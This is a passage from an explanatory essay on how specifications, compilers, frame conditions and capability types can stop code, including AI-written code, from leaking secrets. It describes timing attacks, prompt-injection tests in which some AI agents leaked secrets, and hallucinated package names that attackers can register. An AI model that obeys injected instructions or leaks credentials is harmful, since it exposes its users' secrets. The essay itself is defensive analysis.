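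Secrecy is behavioural in a broad sense. If two programs have the same set of traces, with the same probabilities, an observer who sees only those traces can learn the same amount from either, even if the programs use different algorithms or languages. A defender of behavioural specification can therefore accept everything in the theory of noninterference.

The defender can't reduce secrecy to a list of acceptable input-output pairs. A list can guarantee secrecy by fixing every public output, but it also rules out programs that keep the secret and choose their outputs differently. This limits what StrongDM's satisfaction score can measure. Even a perfect judge can't distinguish a random identifier from one computed from the key if it assesses each run separately. It would need to compare runs with different keys.

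Whoever writes a specification also has to say which inputs are secret and who might be watching. Goguen and Meseguer held that security requirements come from a system's users, and noted that different organisations need different policies. They recommended finding out what the users need, writing it as a formal requirement, modelling the system and then proving that the model meets the requirement, which is the only purely mathematical step.

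The missing requirement for the request service can be stated in one sentence: "For any given request, each identifier must be equally likely whatever the key is." This excludes the program that returns its key and the one that adds the request's number to it, but leaves the agent free to choose how to generate the identifiers. However, it covers only the identifiers, so the service could still reveal the key through something else an observer can measure, such as its running time.

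## What can leak while every output stays correct?

The C language standard's definition of observable behaviour excludes running time. It roughly covers what a program writes to files, the text it shows to a user, and its use of variables marked `volatile`, a label for memory that something outside the program may read or change. A compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, must preserve these things. *As-if rule*, a reference page for C programmers, explains that the compiler may change anything else.

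The C standard describes an imaginary computer that carries out every step as written. Section 5.1.2.3 of the 1999 edition, *Program execution*, allows a real computer to skip a calculation if nothing uses the result and no needed side effect depends on it, which makes programs much faster. Compiler writers have therefore worked under the behavioural view for decades, treating the source code as the specification and the compiled program as the implementation.

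### A password wipe that disappears

Careful programs overwrite a password once they have used it. Otherwise it may stay in memory, where an attacker could find it later, for example in the file that some systems save after a crash. In C, the code might look like this:

```
void log_in(void) {
    char password[64];
    read_password(password);
    check(password);
    memset(password, 0, 64);    // overwrite with zeros
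}
```

The program never reads the array after the last line, so the zeros can't affect any file or message, and the compiler may delete the line. Morgan's programmer could delete the step that overwrote a key for much the same reason. Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful*, write that security-minded developers have long known about the problem and devised workarounds. But these don't always work. Ojeda (2021), in *memset_explicit*, a proposal to the C standards committee, cites a bug report about a wipe that the compiler had removed from Linux's random-number code.

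In 2015, D’Silva, Payer and Song, in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, studied cases in which the compiler works as designed, and researchers have even proved the optimisation correct, but the compiled program loses a protection that the source code had. In one of their examples, a program loads a secret only if it is running in a trusted environment:

```
secret = 0;                     // as written
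if (trusted) secret = KEY;

secret = KEY;                   // after optimisation
if (!trusted) secret = 0;
```

Both versions finish with the same value, but the second puts the key in memory even where the environment isn't trusted.

D'Silva and colleagues describe a correctness proof as a game to explain why such proofs miss these cases. An analyst picks a run of the compiled program, and the compiler writer must answer with a run of the source program that looks the same to the observer. If the observer sees only each function's inputs and outputs, the compiler writer can always answer. If the observer also sees what remains in memory, the analyst can pick a run that leaves the password there. The compiler writer then loses, because every run of the source program leaves zeros there. D'Silva and colleagues conclude that existing proof methods are good enough but need a more detailed model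 of the machine.

Checking is harder with the more detailed model, though. *Securing a Compiler Transformation* (2016) considers a compiler that has removed some apparently useless writes. A computer can check efficiently whether the program still gives the right results. But no method can always determine whether the removal created a new leak, and no efficient method is known even for programs with a finite number of states. The paper instead offers a version of the optimisation that runs efficiently and avoids creating new leaks in the first place.

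Programmers and compiler writers also disagree about who is at fault. Xu, Lu and colleagues observe in *Silent Bugs Matter* that compiler developers expect users to know the language's rules, while users may wrongly assume that their code stays secure. When a user reported a deleted wipe to the developers of GCC, a widely used compiler, one replied that GCC was guaranteed to preserve only what the C standard specifies.

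The 2023 edition of the C standard includes a function, `memset_explicit`, for erasing data in memory without the compiler removing the erasure. The committee had trouble defining it because erasing the data has no observable effect on the imaginary computer that the standard uses to describe how programs behave. The definition instead states a purpose, "to make sensitive information stored in the object inaccessible", and a footnote adds that the compiler should never drop the write. *Implement `memset_explicit`*, a discussion among LLVM compiler developers, begins with the question of how inaccessible the information has to be. Copies may survive in the processor's registers or in memory that the system has moved to disk. The committee voted 8 to 7, with 6 abstentions, on whether to mention such copies, and recorded no clear consensus.

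### Guessing a secret one byte at a time

An attacker who can measure time may not need access to memory. Suppose a server compares a visitor's guess with a 16-byte secret:

```
def equal(secret, guess):
    for i in range(16):
        if secret[i] != guess[i]:
            return False
    return True
```

Each byte has 256 possible values. An attacker who learns only whether a guess was right may have to try every combination:

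256^16 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38 guesses

But this function stops at the first mismatch, so it runs slightly longer when the first byte is right. The attacker can try all 256 values of the first byte, keep the one with the slowest reply and move on to the second. For the last byte, the answer itself changes from False to True. In the worst case, the attack takes

16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses

Every answer the function gives is correct, so it passes any test of its outputs, and we could prove it functionally correct.

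Real measurements are noisy because other activity also delays replies. If the attacker repeats each guess 1,000 times and averages the results, the total rises to about four million, which is still practical. *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts* (Lau, 2026) recounts that in 1996 Paul Kocher recovered secret keys from RSA, a common encryption system, by timing its operations. By 2005, David Brumley and Dan Boneh had done this to a server across a network.

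*Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, 2024) describes a PIN check that uses C's standard function for comparing text, which also stops at the first mismatch. Limiting guesses would help, and Athalye's specification for such a device allows ten wrong ones. But the device must record each failure before it replies. Otherwise, an attacker who sees that a guess was wrong can cut the power before the device counts it. The iPhone 5s had a bug of this kind.

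### Adding leakage to the trace

The usual repair is to compare all 16 bytes whatever happens:

```
def equal(secret, guess):
    difference = 0
    for i in range(16):
        difference = difference | (secret[i] ^ guess[i])
    return difference == 0
```

The operation `^` gives zero only if the two bytes match, and `|` keeps a record of any mismatch. Both versions of the function return the same answers, but they make different decisions along the way:

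| Guess | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| First byte wrong | 1 comparison, then stops | 16 comparisons |
| First byte right, second wrong | 2 comparisons, then stops | 16 comparisons |
| Only the last byte wrong | 16 comparisons | 16 comparisons |

Researchers express this difference in a specification by adding a leakage trace to the record of each run. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2025) uses the standard form of trace, which lists the result of every branch (a point where the program chooses what to do next) and every memory address the program reads or writes, but not the values stored at those addresses. The addresses matter because a processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast cache, so an attacker who shares the machine can sometimes work out which addresses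 a program used.

A program is "constant-time" if, for every pair of runs r₁ and r₂:

public_in(r₁) = public_in(r₂) ⟹ leakage(r₁) = leakage(r₂)

The constant-time rule is noninterference with the leakage trace as an extra public output. Despite its name, the rule allows a program's running time to vary from day to day, as long as its branches and memory addresses don't depend on a secret.

*Verifying Constant-Time Implementations* (Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues, 2016) shows how hard the rule can be to follow. Its example copies part of an array, starting from a secret position. The obvious program checks whether each item is in the range to be copied, so its branches reveal the position. A second version replaces the check with arithmetic. It always takes the same branches, but it keeps writing to the first slot of the output until it reaches the secret position and then moves on, so the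 addresses it writes to reveal the position. It also uses division, which on some processors takes longer for some numbers than for others.

The final version avoids all three leaks by comparing every item of the array with every slot of the output. To copy 100 items from an array of 1,000, it makes 100,000 comparisons, while the first version made one pass of 1,000 steps.

Sometimes a leak is harmless because the program is about to reveal the same fact anyway. Almeida and colleagues describe a program that checks whether an encrypted message is genuine and, if it isn't, stops without decrypting it. The branch depends on the secret key, but the sender will learn that the program rejected the message. Their tool, ct-verif, allows this by comparing only runs with the same public inputs and the same public outputs. That exception also lets a login system act on the answer from `equal`.

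Like self-composition, ct-verif combines two runs into one program. Two runs of a constant-time program must take the same branches, so the combined program needs no more paths than the original, which makes it easier to verify than usual. The tool could therefore check existing code from several cryptographic libraries automatically, once someone had labelled the public inputs and outputs.

### Leaks that the compiler adds

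A compiler may turn the slow comparison back into the fast one. In *How Optimisations undermine Cryptographic Software*, Meusel (2026) wrote a password check in C++ whose loop has the comment "no side-channel: just keep comparing". GCC 15.2 compiled it into a loop that stops at the first mismatch. The answer is always False after a mismatch, so stopping early doesn't change the output.

Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for such changes in eight widely used cryptographic libraries. They compiled the libraries for six kinds of processor, using many versions of GCC and LLVM at several optimisation levels, which produced 5,716 working programs. They ran each cryptographic operation eight times, changing only the secret key, and compared the branches and addresses. They excluded leaks they could trace to the source code.

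They found at least one compiler-made branch that depended on the key in 429 of the programs (7.5%), and at least one such address in 368 (6.4%). Five of the eight libraries were affected. One was HACL*, whose developers had formally verified its source code to be free of such leaks. The leak was in a function that chooses between two values, x and y, according to a secret condition:

`r = (y & mask) | (x & ~mask)`

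The mask is all ones or all zeros, so this line selects a value without a branch. LLVM's optimiser recognised the pattern as a choice between two values. It then produced a branch for some processors, and for others a load from an address that depended on the secret. The proof still held for the source code, but it didn't cover the compiled code.

Not every leak of this kind lets an attacker recover a key, and Schneider and colleagues didn't try to measure how many do. They may also have missed some, since eight runs can't cover every key. The problem seems likely to persist, because newer compilers tended to add more leaks than older ones. Leaks also appeared when the researchers made harmless-looking changes to code that had compiled safely, such as moving one line into its own function.

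Reading the source code would not have revealed these leaks, because the source was written to avoid them. A coding agent could follow every published rule for constant-time code and still deliver a program that leaks, or a safe program could start to leak after a compiler upgrade. To find such leaks, both those who want to read AI-written code and those who want to judge it by its behaviour would have to examine the compiled program.

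Turning off optimisation is a poor solution. D'Silva and colleagues cite a slowdown of about five times for code that follows the source step by step, and Schneider and colleagues still found some leaks without optimisation. *Fun with flags* (Geimer and Maurice, 2025) instead investigates which optimisations cause the leaks and how developers can disable only those.

### Proofs that reach the machine code

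A compiler proven to keep constant-time code constant-time would solve the problem for every program at once. CompCert is a C compiler with a computer-checked proof that its output behaves as the source code requires. In 2020, Gilles Barthe and colleagues published work on a version that also preserves the constant-time property. Conoly and colleagues report that Barthe's team adapted 17 of CompCert's 20 steps. According to Schneider and colleagues, few developers use such compilers because they support fewer processors and produce slower programs than GCC and LLVM.

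The CompCert work also assumed that the source program leaves no choices open, but real specifications do leave some, such as where in memory to put a temporary array. If the compiler decides, the same program can have different leakage traces on the same inputs, so the two-run rule would reject it, just as it would reject the honest service with random identifiers. The compiler needs this freedom, but it must not use a secret to make the choice.

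Conoly and colleagues specify what may leak as well as what the program must return. In their example, a program reads a username, which may leak, and a passphrase, which may not. The specification requires that

there is a function f such that, in every run, leakage = f(username)

The order of the words matters because it requires one function to work for all passphrases, so the function can't contain any of them. If we could pick a new function for each run, we could pick one that always returns that run's passphrase, and the rule would forbid nothing. The rule checks each run separately, but it still limits what the runs can reveal together because they all share the same function f.

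Their basic rule for a compiler is similarly flexible. The compiled program doesn't have to produce the same leakage trace as the source program, but it must be possible to calculate its trace from the source program's:

leakage(compiled) = q(leakage(source))

Here q is a fixed function for each program. If the source program's leakage doesn't depend on the passphrase, neither does the compiled program's. The compiler can still remove steps or rearrange memory. Conoly and colleagues needed stronger rules for the choices the compiler makes itself. These rules state which information may influence which choice.

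They proved that their compiler for Bedrock2, a language similar to C, follows such rules, and used it to prove that several core cryptographic routines don't leak secrets. The result covers the machine code that a RISC-V processor runs, but not the processor itself. It applies only to programs that finish, although the researchers expect they can extend it to servers that run indefinitely.

### Proofs that include the processor

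A program's branches and addresses are only a model of what an attacker can measure. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that broke this model on nearly every fast processor sold since the mid-1990s. To save time, these processors guess which way a branch will go and start work on that path. If the guess is wrong, they discard the results, but the discarded work may have brought data into the cache. An attacker can make the processor use a secret in that discarded work, then find traces of the secret by timing cache accesses. Lau notes that even code that followed the constant-time rules wasn't safe, because the rules covered only the steps the program was supposed to take.

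Athalye's proofs cover both the software and the hardware of hardware security modules, small separate computers that keep a key and use it on request without revealing it. One module, which signs certificates, is specified in 40 lines and implemented in 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines describing the circuits. Athalye proved that someone who watches the signals on the device's wires at every clock cycle learns only what the specification allows. The method, information-preserving refinement, has the same aim as Morgan's, but its observer also sees when each signal arrives.

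Lau applies a similar idea to processors that run software from several owners. One part of her thesis proves that programs sharing a processor behave as if each had its own machine, so none can learn about the others from delays. The other part proves that a processor's timing reveals only what a written contract permits. For example, a circuit may multiply faster when one of the numbers is zero. Its contract allows the timing to depend on whether a number is zero, and on nothing else about the numbers. The contract doesn't specify how many clock cycles a multiplication takes, so engineers can still make the circuit faster. Software that handles secrets then has to avoid revealing whether a secret number is zero.

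Lau combined the processor proof with an automatic check of the software to get a single result about a cryptographic program's timing at every clock cycle. The result covers processors designed with such proofs in mind, but does not cover ordinary commercial processors.

### How far a wider view helps

Defenders of the behavioural view can reply to all these examples that the observer should see more. A tester who inspects leftover memory will catch the missing wipe, and one who records branches will catch the early exit. The proofs by Conoly and colleagues, Athalye, and Lau show that this approach can work for real programs and even whole devices. D'Silva and colleagues' diagnosis also supports it, since they blame the model of the machine and not the idea of comparing behaviour.

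The wider view can also protect against undiscovered attacks. A list of known attacks compiled before 2018 would have omitted Spectre. Lau's contracts limit everything that affects timing at the level of clock cycles, so they also cover unknown attacks that work through timing.

But someone still has to decide what to assume the observer can measure. Intel designed SGX, a processor feature, to protect programs even from the machine's operating system, but excluded this type of side channel from the attacks SGX was meant to resist. According to Lau, researchers then used such channels to extract SGX's central cryptographic keys. Athalye's proof does not cover power consumption or heat, which attackers close to a device may also measure. Saxe's customer could not tell the two circuits apart from their external wires, but might have been able to by comparing the temperatures of the bricks.

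Measuring total running time isn't enough either. Schneider and colleagues point out that tools that time a program from outside miss many leaks, while some attackers can follow its execution almost instruction by instruction. A tester who measures only total running time might therefore approve a program that such an attacker could break.

Each addition to what the observer can see also removes some of the freedom that makes behavioural specifications attractive, and how much it removes depends on the specification's wording. If a specification required every compiled program to have exactly the same timing as its source, compilers could hardly optimise anything. A requirement that timing not depend on secrets is far less restrictive, because the programmer and compiler can still choose any timing that reveals nothing about them. It can still be burdensome, as the array example shows, so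 it makes sense to apply it only to code that handles secrets.

For the function that compares a guess with a secret, the specification could require that the branches taken and the addresses used in the compiled program depend on nothing about the secret except the final answer, though they may depend on the guess. This rules out the version that stops at the first mismatch and allows the one that always compares 16 bytes. A tool can check the requirement without anyone reading the source code, but the check has to be repeated whenever an agent rewrites the function or the team changes compilers.

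## How can a specification rule out side effects it does not list?

A postcondition doesn't limit what else a function may change. A version of `upload` would satisfy its specification if it stored the file and returned the right checksum, even if it also logged the key, deleted another customer's files and emailed the uploaded file to a stranger. Nobody can list every such act, so the specification needs a general clause that rules out any effect left unmentioned.

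### The frame problem

AI researchers met this difficulty before software engineers named it. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in logic so that a machine could reason about their results. Suppose one rule states that painting a block red makes it red. To conclude that the block is still on the table afterwards, the machine needs another rule, that painting doesn't move blocks. It needs a similar rule for almost every other combination of an action and a fact, a difficulty known as the frame problem.

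In 1980 Raymond Reiter proposed assuming by default that a fact stays true unless there is reason to think it has changed. Lifschitz writes in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that the idea remained suspect for years, until advances in logic programming and automatic solvers vindicated it.

Reiter also helped bring the problem to software engineering. In *And nothing else* (1993, expanded in 1995), Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter pointed out that specifications with preconditions and postconditions become long and hard to change because they can't express "changes nothing else". If a system has 20 operations and 50 pieces of data, stating everything that each operation leaves alone takes nearly 1,000 clauses. Adding one more piece of data means revising all 20 specifications. Inheritance makes this worse, because a programmer can extend a class with data that the author of the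 original specification didn't know about.

Their 1995 solution was to list, for each piece of data, the operations that may change it. For the log that version B of `upload` writes to, the rule might be:

log_before ≠ log_after ⟹ operation ∈ {record_login, record_error}

Version B breaks this rule because it changes the log and isn't on the list. The rule also covers functions that nobody has written yet.

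*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) illustrates the same problem for AI agents with a robot that knocks over a vase because its goal is only to move a box. Researchers then tried penalising agents for unnecessary changes to their surroundings, mostly in small simulated worlds, but found it hard to define which changes matter. Developers of today's agents rely mainly on permissions, confirmation requests and sandboxes.

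### Repairing the upload function

The more common solution is a frame condition, which lists what a function may change and requires everything else to stay as it was. A first attempt for `upload` might be:

```
upload(file, key)
    requires  key gives access to store
    modifies  store
    ensures   store contains file
    ensures   result == checksum(file)
```

If M is the set of places the function may change, the `modifies` line means that for every place p outside M:

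value_after(p) = value_before(p)

Version A passes. Version B fails because it changes `shared_log`, which is not in M.

But the clause is too broad, because a function that emptied the store before adding the new file would also pass. If the store keeps each file under its checksum, the author can write `modifies store[checksum(file)]` instead, which protects every other file.

Now suppose the store is on another computer. The function has to send a message, so the frame condition must permit use of the network:

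`modifies store[checksum(file)], network`

A new version, C, could change only what the clause permits and still leak the key by putting it in the new file's description, which anyone browsing the store can read. Restricting messages to the storage service's address would stop the function from emailing strangers, but it wouldn't stop version C. A frame condition limits only where a program can write, so the specification also needs a secrecy rule, such as noninterference, to limit what the program writes there.

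A function could also write a secret key to a log and delete the entry before returning. Comparing the log before and after the call would show no change, although someone might have read the key in between. A stricter check examines every write as well as the final result.

### Clauses that a verifier can check

Frama-C, a set of tools for analysing C programs, checks frame conditions written as `assigns` clauses. Sevenhuijsen, Etemadi and Nyberg (2024), in *VeCoGen*, give a contract for a function that adds two numbers. Without its limits on the size of the numbers, it is:

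```
requires \valid(result);
assigns  *result;
ensures  *result == x + y;
```

Here `result` is the address where the function must put the sum, and the function may change only the memory at that address. The clause permits the change but doesn't require it, as Marché (2008) explained to a Frama-C user in *assigns*. The `ensures` line requires the function to store the right sum.

Language models can write code that satisfies such contracts. Sevenhuijsen and colleagues gave their tool 15 programming problems, and for 13 of them it produced C code that Frama-C proved correct. The problems were small enough to solve without loops, and people wrote the contracts.

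Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, checks every write a method makes against the method's `modifies` clause. According to Microsoft Research's *Dafny Quick Reference*, a method may change the objects listed in the clause and any objects it creates. New objects are safe to change because the caller wasn't relying on them.

In Dafny, a method without a `modifies` clause can't change any existing object, but in Frama-C, a function without an `assigns` clause may change anything. A coding agent that forgets the `assigns` line when drafting a C contract therefore leaves the function's side effects unrestricted. OpenJML, a verifier for Java, lets the author write `assignable \nothing` for a method that only returns a value.

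Frame conditions can conflict with Parnas's principle of information hiding. If a public contract lists every private variable that a method may change, callers learn how the module stores its data. An example in the Dafny reference manual avoids this. A square and a triangle store their positions differently, but the contract for moving either one is `modifies this`, which covers the whole object. A caller who moves the triangle can conclude that the square hasn't moved, without knowing how either shape stores its position. For a structure made of many objects, the lecture notes *Software Specification* describe a variable that holds the set of those objects. The contract can name that set even if its contents change.

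Dafny also deals with the inheritance problem that Borgida and colleagues described. If a new class replaces an inherited method, the replacement may change only what the original was allowed to change:

modifies(replacement) ⊆ modifies(original)

These clauses apply to a program's memory, which doesn't include a log on disk. A verifier can catch version B only if the specification includes the log, for example as a variable that the contract for `shared_log.write` lists as modified.

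### The frame rule of separation logic

Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, makes "and nothing else changes" part of the proof system. Its frame rule is:

from {P} C {Q}, conclude {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

As in Hoare's notation, P is the precondition and Q the postcondition, here of a program C. The expression P ∗ R means that memory can be divided into two separate parts, with P true of one and R true of the other. The rule allows anyone who has proved something about the first part to conclude that the second part stays the same. (In the standard version, C also must not assign to any variable that R mentions.)

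The two parts have to be separate. Suppose addresses x and y both hold the number 3, and a program changes the number at x to 4. Then y still holds 3 if x and y are different addresses, but holds 4 if they are two names for the same address. An ordinary "and" in place of the ∗ would allow the second case, and the rule would give the false conclusion that y still holds 3.

For `upload`, let S be the files already in the store and L the contents of the log. We first prove a statement about the store alone:

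{store(S)} upload {store(S ∪ {file})}

The frame rule then gives:

{store(S) ∗ log(L)} upload {store(S ∪ {file}) ∗ log(L)}

The log is unchanged, although the first statement doesn't mention it. The same reasoning applies to a mailbox, a billing table or anything else separate from the store. The first statement can't be proved for Version B, because separation logic requires the precondition to cover all the memory that the program touches, and Version B touches the log, which this precondition doesn't include. This approach requires someone to describe how the program divides its memory and construct the proofs. Data that several parts of a program use at once needs more complicated rules.

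### Code that can use only what it receives

A sandbox restricts side effects without a proof. The operating system, or another program, blocks attempts to open files or make connections outside a permitted set. This works for code in any language, but the limits usually apply to a whole program. If a server's login code needs to write to the log, the sandbox has to let the whole server write there, including `upload`.

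Capabilities allow finer control. A capability is a value that gives whoever holds it the right to use a particular resource, such as one file. In a capability-safe language, code can't forge these values and can use only the ones it has received. Version B works because `shared_log` is available everywhere in the program. If `upload` had to receive its resources, it might be:

```
def upload(file, key, store):
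    store.put(file, key)
    return checksum(file)
```

This function can't access a log unless `store` provides one. Its first line shows which resources it can reach, which is useful when nobody reads the rest. But the traditional version of this approach is awkward, because if a function deep inside a program needs the log, every function that leads to it has to pass the log along.

Effect types make such permissions part of a function's type, so the compiler can check them. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines effect types with capabilities, using an experimental feature of Scala 3. A function of type `String -> Unit` takes text and cannot use any tracked resource. One of type `String ->{f} Unit` may use the resource f, such as a file. If a function uses a resource that its type doesn't permit, the compiler rejects the code before it runs.

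Odersky and colleagues use this to restrict AI agents. The agent writes each action as a short Scala program, and the contents of secret files arrive in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent can process these contents only with functions that have no access to resources. For instance, it can ask a trusted model to summarise a secret report, but the summary stays in the wrapper. This would also help with version C, because an agent couldn't put a wrapped key in a file's description. A trusted storage function would have to unwrap the key, so people could concentrate on checking that function.

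The researchers tested two models on 131 tasks each, most of which included an attempt to trick the agent into revealing secrets. With the wrapper, neither model leaked any. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The researchers designed these tests themselves, but they also adapted an existing benchmark, AgentDojo, on which their system blocked every attack except one.

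The restrictions had little effect on ordinary work. On simulated customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with the system than with standard tools. On repairs to real software, MiniMax M2.5's success rate fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. The reusable part of the system is about 1,000 lines of Scala, which an expert has to write.

The type system doesn't prevent leaks through timing. It also can't control what an outside program does once the agent has started it, so Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox for security-critical systems.

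### Proving safety at one interface

Another approach is to send every side effect through a small set of functions and require proof that each call is safe. *Proof-Carrying Code Completions* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, 2024) proposes this for Dafny code written by language models. It builds on George Necula's 1997 work, in which the supplier of a program also provides a proof that the recipient can check.

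The user chooses a safety property, such as "no file path may contain `..`". Each function in the interface that could violate it gets a precondition, and the model must write code that provably meets the precondition at every call. Dafny's verifier checks the proof, so the user doesn't have to trust the model or the company that runs it. The whole task doesn't need a specification, and the same property can be reused for many programs.

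Kamran and colleagues tried this on one task, joining a filename to the folder `/home/user/documents/`. GPT-4's ordinary Python version accepted the name `../../etc/passwd`, in which each `..` moves up one folder, so an attacker could reach files elsewhere on the computer. With the interface, GPT-4 wrote a Dafny version that passed the verifier on its first attempt, for about 11 cents.

But GPT-4's function merely requires, as its own precondition, that the filename contain no dangerous pattern. It doesn't check the name, so the caller must ensure that the condition holds. This is a sound way to build a proof, but some code must still check what the user typed. The researchers also translated the safety properties into preconditions by hand, and the prototype covers only file operations.

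For `upload`, the interface could include a logging function whose precondition is that the message doesn't contain the key. This would stop version B, but a version that wrote the key backwards would pass. Kamran and colleagues cite work by Julien Vanegue showing that even a program with a valid safety proof can have harmful side effects that its specification can't detect.

The later system from Odersky and colleagues also sends all of an agent's actions through one library, but relies on types instead of individual proofs. Types can enforce fewer properties than a full proof, but they regard types as a practical compromise because precise formal specifications are often unavailable.

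### Lists of permissions and lists of prohibitions

A specification can list what a program may do or what it must not do. Kamran and colleagues' examples include both kinds. A ban on paths containing `..` is a prohibition, while a rule that the program may write only to files ending in `.txt` or `.md` is a permission. The difference is easy to see with two possible rules for `upload`:

| What the code does besides storing the file | "May change only the new file's entry" | "Must not write the key to a log" |
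|---|---|---|
| Writes the key to a log | Rejected | Rejected |
| Emails the key to a stranger | Rejected | Accepted |
| Deletes another customer's file | Rejected | Accepted |
| Updates a harmless count of uploads | Rejected | Accepted |

The last row shows a drawback of a permission list. If the team wants the count, someone has to notice the problem and extend the list. If an agent asks for new permissions often enough, people may start approving them without thinking. Odersky and colleagues note that users often ignore confirmation requests for this reason.

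A prohibition list is less restrictive than a permission list, but it covers only the dangers its author thought of, as Astro's developers found with repeatedly encoded addresses. For side effects, a permission list is usually the better starting point, because a function should change only a few things and its author can name them. Prohibitions are still useful where permissions have to be broad. For example, a function that writes to a log must have access to it, so it also needs a rule about what the log may contain.

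A short permission list can also allow more than it appears to. Odersky and colleagues suggest restricting agents to specific outside commands, such as `git diff` and `sbt`. But `sbt`, a build tool for Scala, runs code from the project's build files, so an agent that can edit those files can make `sbt` do almost anything the sandbox allows. Permissions can also be dangerous in combination, for example if an agent may read a secret file and then send a message.

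### Imported packages

Most programs import packages, which are code that other people have written and published. In most languages, a package runs with all the permissions of the program that imports it. If `upload` uses a package to compute the checksum, that package could write to the log or send the key elsewhere. A verifier can rule this out only if it can check the package's code or has a reliable contract for it. Otherwise the package becomes part of the trusted base. Security rules don't necessarily help, since they led Andročec's agents to use more packages.

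Installing a package can also run code before the program calls any of its own functions. A frame condition on `upload` doesn't apply to that code.

Language models add another risk because they sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name and wait for someone to follow the model's advice. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) measured this in 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The researchers also took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name appeared every time, so attackers can predict many of these mistakes.

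The best models have improved little on the commercial figure, but an open model can now match them. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and one open model, DeepSeek V3.2. For each model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages it mentioned didn't exist. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so a malicious package published under one of those names could reach users of several companies' models.

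Smaller models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, invented an average of 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended. Retrieval, which gives a model relevant reference material, reduced this to 11.5%. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), a study of code from real conversations with chatbots, also found fewer invented packages from newer models, and the names those models did invent tended to appear only once.

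Attackers don't seem to be exploiting most of these names. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, and at least one of those 25 packages contained malware. Part of Churilov's list had been public by accident during that time. The published names were no more likely to be registered than the others, but the study could have detected only a large difference. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously belonged to malicious packages.

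Spracklen and colleagues point out that it is not enough to check that a package exists, because an attacker may already have created it. *PackMonitor* (2026) aims to stop models from inventing package names by monitoring their output as they write, but a package that exists can still be malicious. A list of approved packages and versions is safer, provided that someone has examined them and the agent can't add to the list.

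A capability-safe language can limit the damage from a bad package. Odersky and colleagues' system lets an agent's code use outside libraries only if they follow the same safety rules or a person has marked them as safe. A checksum package that followed those rules could receive the file's contents without access to the key, the log or the network. Its installation script would still run outside the language's control, so the team would need to install the package in a sandbox without credentials.

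## Can a specification capture what people intend?

"Intent" can mean the purpose of whoever wrote the code, or what the person who asked for the software wants. A specification can express much of what the requester wants, but it can't require the author to have meant well, because the author's purpose isn't a property of the program. For example, a package that sends its user's key to a stranger may be malware, or its author may have forgotten to remove a debugging line.

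### Error or malice

Suppose two programmers each write version B of `upload`. One logs the key to track down a fault and forgets to delete the line. The other logs it to steal it. Their programs match character for character, so they have the same traces, side effects and leaks. Any check that uses only the program, whether by reading it or running it, must give the same result for both.

A frame condition excludes version B whatever its author intended, but the author's intent affects what the team should do next. If the line was an honest mistake, the team can delete it and replace the key, but if it was sabotage, the team should also check everything else that person wrote.

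To find out which it was, the team needs evidence about where the code came from, such as who submitted the change and how they explained it. If a coding agent wrote the line, the team can check its instructions, the documents it read and its session log. These records might show that the agent copied the line from an example or followed an instruction an attacker had hidden in a web page.

Thompson's tampered compiler shows that source code may not reveal what a program does, let alone why someone wrote it. Thompson concluded in a 1984 lecture that people who run software they didn't write also have to decide whether to trust those who did.

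### What a specification assumes about the world

People who request software usually want to change something in the world outside the computer. In 1997 Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published a framework that connects such wishes to a program's behaviour. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a page for students, restates their definitions. The environment is the part of the world that matters to the project. A requirement describes what the customer wants to be true there, while domain knowledge describes how the environment behaves regardless of the software. A specification also describes something the customer wants, but in a form that programmers can implement directly. Jackson writes that programmers should be able to build the machine from the specification without knowing anything more about the environment.

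Axel van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, writes the relationship as an argument:

specification + assumptions + facts about the world ⟹ requirement

A program that meets its specification gives the customer what they wanted if the assumptions and facts are true, but it may fail the customer if an assumption is false.

Van Lamsweerde's example is a car with an automatic handbrake, which should release when the driver wants to set off and at no other time. Software can't detect a wish, so the specification uses something it can measure:

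if the sensor reports that the engine is speeding up, release the brake

This works only if the sensor is accurate, the brake responds to the software, and the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator to set off. But an engine also speeds up when the air conditioning starts, so on a hot day the brake could release while the driver wants the car to stay still, even though the software met its specification. Engineers could fix this by making the software ignore changes caused by the air conditioning, or by giving the driver a button.

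Zave sums up the 1997 paper by writing that, for requirements, the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing." Secrecy also depends on the environment. Suppose a team accepts version B of `upload` because only trusted staff can read the logs. A year later, someone starts sending them to an outside company for analysis, which exposes the key even though neither the code nor the specification has changed.

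### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and a passenger died.

The aircraft had three ways to slow down. Spoilers are panels on the wings that rise to reduce lift, reversers turn the engines' thrust forwards, and the wheels have brakes. Spoilers and reversers can be dangerous in flight, so the aircraft's automatic systems kept them locked until sensors indicated that it was on the ground. The official Polish accident report, transcribed at the University of Bielefeld (1996), gives the rules:

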